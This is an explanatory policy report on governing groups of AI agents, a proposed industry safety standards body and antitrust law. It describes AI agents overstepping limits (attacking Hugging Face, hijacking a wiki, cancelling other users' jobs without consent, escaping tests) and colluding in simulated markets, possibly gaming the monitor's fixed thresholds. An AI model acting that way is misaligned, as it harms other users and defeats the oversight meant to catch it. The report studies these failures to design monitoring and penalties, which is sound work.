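The market's rules would bind only the agents that enter it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, in a separate incident that Paliskara and colleagues mention, hijacked a public wiki. An ID system does little against agents that have escaped a developer's tests, so shared checks can't replace good containment inside each company.

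### Public rules with penalties

Tomašev and colleagues ended with a call for others to develop these ideas. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, answered with a more specific design, the governance graph. It lists the standings an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. An invented market for delivery services, in which competing agents must not divide the customers among themselves, might use this one:

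| Current standing | What happens | New standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The monitor finds signs of collusion | Warning: the agent trades under closer watch |
| Warning | The monitor finds a second violation | Suspended: the agent can't trade for a week |
| Warning | The agent behaves well for 30 days | Active |
| Suspended | The week ends | Active |

A public file called the manifest sets out these rules in advance. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, such as prices and sales. Another, the Controller, applies the penalties listed in the manifest, and the system logs every action. The system doesn't need access to an agent's inner workings, so a developer could take part without revealing how its model works.

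Penalties should make breaking the rules unprofitable. If p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, and S is the cost of the penalty, then p × S must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an agent an extra $100 and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least $400.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the graph is much easier to verify than the agents themselves, because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, but there is only one graph to check. This is too optimistic, because a new, more capable agent might find a more profitable violation or a better way to hide one, and someone would then have to recheck the graph.

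Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market in a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*. Two AI agents, each running a firm, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The more they made in total, the lower the price. They could not talk to each other, but they could see past sales and prices. Each could keep prices up by leaving one product to the other firm.

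The researchers used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime. One regime had no rules against collusion, another included a written ban in the agents' instructions, and the third used a governance graph that imposed warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and suspensions.

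| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban had almost no effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the threat of punishment was rarely enough by itself. The graph issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty.

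The result is also less general than it looks, because the Oracle and the collusion score used the same two measures: how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The agents may have learned to avoid what the Oracle monitored, and might still have colluded in another way, such as by both making less of everything. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

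Secret triggers, which Tomašev and colleagues prefer, would be harder to game, but companies would then struggle to tell whether the operator was treating them fairly. A sensible compromise would be to publish the prohibitions and penalties but show the exact triggers only to an independent auditor.

### Why more agents can mean less safety

Adding agents does not automatically add checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

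The agents could not meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even with no unnecessary treatment, so the agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

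In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't assume that a model will work safely in a team on one task because it did so on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a much weaker explanation there.

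Peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of the system. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead similarly raised teams running Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

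The experiments used only Claude models, and their target was the single agent's balance between safety and cost. Even so, they give reason not to assume that a network is safe because its members passed their tests separately. The second layer of defence might encourage people to make that assumption.

All the agents in those teams had the same goals. Paliskara and colleagues studied groups of agents that each served a different person, in 77 scenarios where people had to share something, and compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In these tests, the separate agents could message one another.

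| What people shared | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and made bookings. One user had a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

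When groups of agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Inactivity is inefficient, but cancelling another user's job is closer to the kind of harm that shared safety rules would need to prevent.

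A team leader helped with the computing budget but made little difference with group orders. When only the leader could check out, 47% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. A rule in the ordering system that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better, and 73% of the failed runs then succeeded.

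This difference matters for networks that span several companies. A team leader needs authority over every agent, but no one has authority over both OpenAI's and Google's agents. The operator of a shared platform can make every agent read its messages without commanding any of them.

Other fixes of this kind may be equally simple. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents received no number in their instructions, 5.12 when all received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Identical agents with the same information may get in one another's way by making the same choice. A platform could help by giving them different information.

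### What a developer gains and loses

The main commercial attraction of shared rules is a larger market. A hospital or a bank may hesitate to let its agent deal with strangers' agents unless it can tell who owns them and what happens if they cheat. Reliable logs could also show that an accident was another company's fault, although they could just as easily show the reverse. (Who is legally responsible for an agent's acts is a separate question.)

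In return, a developer would give up some speed, privacy and control, as described earlier. An outside operator could exclude or suspend its agents, and a circuit breaker might stop a careful company's agents because a careless company's agents had misbehaved. Tomašev and colleagues also want standardised logs that include agents' instructions and tool use, which could expose customers' business information and developers' methods.

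Pierucci and colleagues' approach demands less, since the Oracle has access only to public records. It would therefore be easier to persuade developers to adopt it, but the Oracle could miss agents that collude in private.

### The protocols developers gave away

Developers have already given up control of some of the technology that connects agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to data and tools, in November 2024. Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies find one another and work together.

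Both are now hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software. In June 2025, Google announced in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) that it was transferring the A2A specification, along with software and developer tools. In December, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) launched under the Linux Foundation with three donations: MCP from Anthropic, AGENTS.md (a standard format for project instructions to coding agents) from OpenAI, and goose (a tool for building agents) from the payments company Block.

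The donors gave up exclusive control of these projects but kept their models, their customers and the right to decide what their own agents do. They also kept a good deal of influence. The technology news site The Stack reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and five other companies each paid $350,000 for a say in the new foundation's direction, its budget and which projects it accepts.

Giving the protocols away made commercial sense because a protocol becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, and companies are wary of building on one that a competitor can change at will. An Amazon executive said in the December announcement that a neutral home would let developers "invest confidently" in MCP, which already had more than 10,000 published servers connecting models to tools and data. More than 100 companies supported A2A when Google donated it. Anthropic and Google could expect to gain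 from wider use of their protocols even if their rivals donated nothing, which was not true of the outside checks in the two-company example.

The protocols did not come with rules for how agents should behave. The December announcement mentions MCP's security controls, but it sets no safety test that agents must pass and no penalty for harmful behaviour. Google listed agent identity, delegated authority, security, reputation and governance policy as subjects for further standards, and these cover much of what Tomašev and colleagues' market would need.

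Agents may not follow safety rules even when the rules are written in a shared format. Paliskara and colleagues put rules against overriding other users' choices and checking out too early into an AGENTS.md file. The Claude teams improved, but they still did much worse than the coordinator and continued to override users' choices. Like the written ban in the collusion experiment, the file contained rules but gave no one the means to enforce them.

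### Research is not a promise

Five Google DeepMind researchers wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* as a "call to action", and they say many of the measures they propose still need to be developed. The paper is not Google's policy and doesn't commit Google to building such a market or letting anyone suspend its agents. Likewise, Anthropic employees helped write both studies of agent groups, but that doesn't oblige Anthropic to appoint a safety lead for every team of agents.

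The protocols have been transferred, but the paper's proposals have not yet been announced as commitments. A real commitment could be fairly modest. For example, Google could bar agents without a verified owner from one of its services, or agree to let an outside body suspend its agents from a particular market.

The foundations that now host the protocols are an obvious place to start, because the main competitors already belong to them. Identity standards are probably the easiest to agree on, since they help prevent fraud as well as accidents. Penalties will be much harder to agree on, because the companies paying for influence over the rules would also be the ones whose agents might break them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. For example, in a market where agents can only buy office supplies, a developer could experience having its agents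 suspended while risking little of its business.

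## A shared standards body and the limits of competition law

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private organisation that would write safety rules for all three. It could eventually hold some of the authority that developers have so far kept. But such a broad agreement between rivals could face scrutiny under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law.

### From an essay to a Standards Authority

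The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wrote in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away". He wanted a US-led body to test the most powerful models before release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The reviews could later become a condition of selling in the market. Hassabis expected the industry to pay most of the body's costs, because it would need highly paid specialists and a lot of compute.

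Hassabis's rivals favored other approaches. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day. Altman preferred an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a week after the essay, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) noted that Hassabis's version was quickly gaining support. Hassabis said his talks with the Trump administration had gone well and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

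The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, so the companies went ahead without the government.

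The shared standards body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. No launch seems to have been reported by early December.

This is a smaller job than the one Hassabis described. His body would have tested models itself, with its own experts and computers, whereas the Authority may only tell others how to test them. The Authority may also start certifying auditors after its founders have picked theirs, because the companies that signed the Joint Commitment have promised to hire auditors by 31 December.

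### What FINRA can do that the Authority can't

Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit, and its members' fees fund it. It writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, watches daily trading for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

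FINRA can fine its members or expel them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, for misleading customers and for system failures. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | No one |
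| Rules | Writes them, usually with SEC approval | Would write standards for tests and incident reports |
| Approving people | Licenses brokers | Would certify outside auditors |
| Demanding records | Yes | Not announced |
| Fines | Yes | Not announced |
| Expulsion | Yes, and it usually closes the firm | Not announced, and an expelled developer could keep selling |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |

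The Authority's founders could give it some of these powers by contract. For example, each member might agree to pay a fine of up to $50 million for hiding an incident. But a developer could refuse to sign, or could resign before an investigation finished and lose little except a badge.

Government supervision also gives FINRA legal protection, which matters because punishing a competitor can break antitrust law. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to cut their telephone links to two Texas brokers, without giving the brokers a reason or a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed the brokers to sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. In 1975, by contrast, the Court held that the exchange's fixed commission rates were immune from antitrust law because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them.

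More recently, in 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't put a firm out of business by itself, even with a law behind it. The Authority would have no such law and no agency to review its decisions. By dropping federal oversight, the companies lost the main source of FINRA's power and its legal cover for using it.

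Private bodies can still have influence. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. In 1988 the institute sent a scathing letter to the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty, and the company's top executives soon left. But the government's nuclear regulator had already shut the plant. Most nuclear operators also had regional monopolies at the time, so they could criticise each other without worrying much about market share, whereas AI developers mostly compete for the same customers.

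### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the leading American AI developers of forming a "cartel" and thinks they are using safety as a cover for it. In a blog post on 13 September, he agreed that AI needed guardrails. According to The Straits Times, he saw the dispute as being about who would write the rules, who would have a say in them and whom they would protect.

Even sensible rules can hurt small companies. If a set of tests costs $5 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on them, while a company with sales of $250 million spends 2%. The large company's staff may also have designed the tests around how their own models work. A rule against releasing open weights above a certain capability would have little effect on a developer that keeps its best weights private, but it could destroy the business of one that releases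 them.

The founders would have other advantages. They could help decide which auditors to certify and what counts as an incident. If the Authority ran tests itself, its staff might see a newcomer's model a month before customers did. A coordinated slowdown would also begin while the founders were ahead, so it wouldn't help a challenger that needed three good years to catch up.

Hassabis would presumably answer that he wants to regulate only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and Cohere might never have to submit one. But a bank or a ministry could start asking every supplier for the Authority's certificate, and today's frontier abilities become ordinary within a year or two. Cohere does have a commercial interest, since weak rules for everyone would suit a company trying to catch up, but that doesn't make its complaint wrong.

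Others doubt self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, Stan reports, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, made a similar criticism at a conference in Amsterdam. Clegg knows the subject from Meta, where he helped set up the Oversight Board, a panel the company funds to review its decisions about posts. Lina Khan is a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act.

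Their case is strongest when a rule would cost the founders a lot of money, because the Authority would then have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. FINRA has this conflict too, but the SEC can overrule FINRA.

The founders can reasonably reply that they asked for federal oversight and didn't get it, so the immediate choice is between a private body and none. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start. Hassabis's case for industry money also has some merit, because few governments could quickly buy the computers and hire the people that large-scale testing requires. A private body can also learn how to run these tests while legislators debate, and a later regulator could take over its work.

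None of this is a reason for the three largest companies to control the body, though. They could also model its board on FINRA's, which reserves three seats for small firms and has more members from outside the industry than from inside it. They could charge fees in proportion to revenue and let companies appeal to someone independent. It would be much harder to argue that the Authority was a cartel if Cohere had a vote and a right of appeal.

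### Why rivals can agree on safety but not on speed

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts ask whether an agreement reduces competition in a way that harms customers.

Suppose a town has ten bakeries. Each bakes 100 loaves a day and sells them for $4, taking in $400. If they all agree to bake only 80, the price might rise to $5.50. Each bakery then takes in $440 and spends less on flour, while the town pays more for less bread. The bakers never mentioned prices, but an agreement to limit output works in much the same way as an agreement to raise prices. If they agree instead to keep bits of metal out of the dough, each can still bake as much as it likes and undercut the others.

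Competitors can make both lawful and unlawful agreements in the same technical meetings, as a case against German carmakers shows. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The European Commission did not object to their discussions of a standard filler neck for the tank. But they also agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

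The companies in that case had agreed not to make their products too clean. An AI standards body could do something similar by accident if its minimum standard became the most any member would do. Its rules should therefore leave each developer free to test for longer or install stronger safeguards. An American waiver would give no protection in Europe, where the same companies sell the same models.

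### Safety as a defence

American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, which means they don't ask about the agreement's effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can try to show that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved it.

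Preventing a catastrophe may not be enough to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument, even though the safety risk was real. The society's code of ethics banned engineers from competing on price for a project. The society said that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work, and that bridges and buildings might fall down.

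The Court struck down the ban anyway. It held that the rule of reason doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute", so companies that want one have to ask Congress.

This decision is an obstacle to an agreed slowdown in AI. Developers would be arguing that competition makes them move too fast to be safe, which is almost the same argument the engineers made about price competition. The race models discussed earlier suggest that the claim may be true of AI, but a court might refuse to consider whether it is.

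Safety standards are easier to defend because companies can argue that the standards help competition, without claiming that there is too much of it. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is. A common test lets them compare models, which gives developers a reason to compete on safety.

### Legal routes that already exist

Developers have several ways to reduce antitrust risk without a new exemption. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research ventures. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. The law covers much safety work, including experiments, prototype testing and exchanging research, but it expressly excludes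 agreements to restrict output.

In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that write standards. They qualify only if their procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and include a right of appeal. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. An Authority that three companies ran for themselves might well fail to qualify, so admitting Cohere would have a legal benefit as well as a political one.

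Another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. Felstead thinks it might cover some AI safety research but would prefer Congress to say so. Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years, so companies depend on its renewal.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a service through which firms would share details of cyberattacks. These letters can take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the department promised to answer urgent requests related to the disease within seven days. A letter doesn't stop customers from suing, and a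 later administration can change its mind.

Developers also used to have written guidance on collaboration between competitors, but the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew it in December 2024. Those guidelines had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm, and Felstead wants the agencies to bring them back with a section on AI. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes already give developers more room than the debate over a waiver suggests.

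### Four agreements in order of risk

Much depends on what the companies would agree to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the forms that cooperation between developers might take, from sharing computers to pausing development. The table roughly ranks four of them under American law.

| Agreement | Legal risk | What would make it riskier |
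|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Including prices, product plans or launch dates |
| Testing one another's models | Low to moderate | Letting sales staff see results for unreleased models |
| Common criteria for releasing a model | Moderate | Criteria that shut out rivals or discourage extra care |
| An agreed slowdown | High | Limits that apply to safe and dangerous models alike |

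An incident report helps rivals fix a weakness and leaves them free to compete, but other details shared with it could weaken competition. Suppose OpenAI tells Google that an agent escaped during training. That is useful safety information. But if OpenAI adds that the model will therefore launch in March instead of January, Google learns that it has less need to rush its own release.

The same problem is worse in joint testing, because a rival that tests an unreleased model learns how good it is. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exchange to released models partly because they feared antitrust enforcement. An independent tester could reduce the risk by telling each company only about its own model, so that safety staff get their results without anyone learning a competitor's launch plans.

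Developers could use common release criteria as an ordinary safety standard or as a way to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic pipe, which was about to win approval in an influential fire-safety code. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. They blocked the approval by 394 votes to 390. A jury later awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the liability in 1988.

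The association can be liable too. In 1982 the Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible after volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of a leading manufacturer, used a safety ruling against a smaller rival's product. The Authority would rely heavily on experts from its founders because few other people understand frontier models, so it would need strict rules to keep those experts out of decisions about competitors.

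A slowdown agreement is probably easier to defend under competition law if it restricts only models that fail a test. A rule that each developer must hold back its own model until it passes looks like a product standard. Under one version of the coordinated pause described earlier, every developer stops if any developer's model fails. That may be safer if the failure reveals a danger common to all their models, but it looks much more like an output limit because it also stops companies whose models have passed. An agreement to train nothing larger before next summer would be the hardest to defend because it doesn't depend on a test.

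Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an illegal limit on output. He suggests changing the joint research law to allow restrictions that are demonstrably linked to a particular risk. The process would have to be open, temporary and subject to review.

A developer that slows down by itself doesn't have this problem, because the Sherman Act's ban applies only to agreements. Felstead uses OpenAI's 2018 charter to show how small the difference between acting alone and making an agreement can be. If OpenAI had only promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success, it might have been acting alone. But it also promised to assist the rival, which would presumably have to accept the help. The two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them stopped making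 a competing product.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei said the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". It wouldn't have to take part in them. Such a waiver would let two safety teams compare notes about an escaped agent. The companies' later requests appear to have been more ambitious. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Chief executives could then decide together how fast their products improve.

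The administration objected to the companies' motives. In business jargon, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out, so "moat-digging" means using safety to protect a lead. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, had made a similar point on 15 September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. The regulations would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, didn't name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set AI policy.

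Ferguson's argument applies most strongly to a broad exemption, and he may be more open to a narrower measure. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration among competitors. He could support restoring them without allowing developers to agree on a pace of development.

The president's position was unclear. In September he dismissed the warnings about AI as hoaxes, but at the end of the month he hosted the signing of the Joint Commitment, in which six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The White House's involvement does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, and said that they would have gained no immunity even if government officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it.

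Most of the antitrust experts on a panel consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but saw value in agency guidance such as business review letters. One asked that the agencies reply promptly. Another expected that a standards organisation could address safety within existing law. At least one would consider an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without clear rules.

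Some of the panel's reasons are worth taking seriously. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries presenting anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if officials could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon be asked to excuse it for other social goals. A third thought the major developers had already shown they couldn't be relied on to keep AI safe, and so favored regulation in advance. A business lobby chose the panel, and it was not a poll of the profession, but its members agreed on more than one might expect from people across the political spectrum.

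### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so subscribers get less for their money (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

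Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies only on press reports and executives' own statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies that day as acceptance. They also cite the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

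Courts have some precedent for finding an agreement without a secret meeting. In a 1939 case, a cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the request. They did much of what he asked, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy.

But the companies can plausibly answer that Musk's "Dario is right" could mean only that he shares an opinion. An agreement to slow down would normally set out how much, from when and for how long, and the replies of 12 September contained none of these terms. The companies' later conduct was also uneven, since Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training while nobody reported similar delays at Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI. A court can't infer an agreement merely because several companies did similar things after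 the same accident. Lehane's statement may not help the plaintiffs much either, because the work he confirmed was on a standards body.

Damages would be hard to calculate, because no one knows how good Claude would have been in a faster world, but they could still be large. If a court found that the slowdown had reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for 20 million people over six months, damages would be $120 million and the tripled award would be $360 million. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole sum.

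The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption, which the law generally allows competitors to do together. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December. That is unsurprising less than three months into a class action, since a judge would normally first have to decide whether the complaint describes an illegal agreement.

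### Barrier or excuse

Antitrust law is a weak excuse for avoiding most safety cooperation. In 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, all without an antitrust exemption. *Buist* is about the pace of development, and its plaintiffs would find it much harder to persuade a court that a shared list of jailbreaks made their subscriptions worse.

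Legal caution still slows cooperation between companies, even where the law allows it. The Forum's agreement took about a year of work with experts and lawyers, and a developer may reasonably decide that a useful test of an unreleased model isn't worth another year of such work. Guidance from the agencies would help, and few people on either side of the exemption dispute would have much reason to object.

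Common release criteria are possible under antitrust law, but to make them legally safe the founders would have to give up some control by admitting outsiders, publishing their reasons and letting excluded companies appeal. If they refuse, antitrust law will be a real obstacle to the Authority, and rightly so, because it will be protecting companies like Cohere from the abuse that Gomez described.

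An agreed slowdown is different because competition law does stand in its way. A careful lawyer would probably advise against it even if every chief executive were sincere. This also means that a developer that would rather not slow down can support a pause in public and blame the law for the lack of one.

Outsiders can check for this by looking at what a company does when the law leaves it free to act. Anthropic delayed its own training and promised to admit evaluators without waiting for an agreement, so it has some credibility when it asks for permission to go further. A developer that has done neither, and hasn't requested a business review letter for even a modest plan, has less credibility. An exemption wouldn't make such a company slow down, because it could still decline to sign an agreement. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would work better, and it would largely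 remove the antitrust problem because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

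## How concentrated compute affects the choice

A law that made every frontier developer wait would have to define a frontier developer. Lawmakers usually do this by counting the operations (individual calculations) used to train a model, because few companies can afford the chips for the largest training runs. This concentration of compute also affects how willing developers are to share safety work and how much outsiders can check.

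### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned AI chips with the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100s, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI found that the five together owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024.

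OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of each developer's compute, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
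| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

These figures are rough. Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between research, products and cloud customers. The ranking may also have changed. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026. That bill is growing about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI's. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

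Nvidia supplied most of the compute at the other four large owners, while Google relies mainly on chips of its own design, called TPUs.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and their share had fallen. They owned roughly a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Anthropic alone was using. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, as well as machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close much of the gap.

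### Fewer companies to bring to the table

An agreement is easier to reach and to check when there are only a few large companies. If Anthropic had to match twenty competitors instead of five, and each still had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them were careful would fall from about 33% to about 1%.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, so an inspector could find the data centres without the company's help. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a company that pauses training can use the same chips to answer customers' questions. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers.

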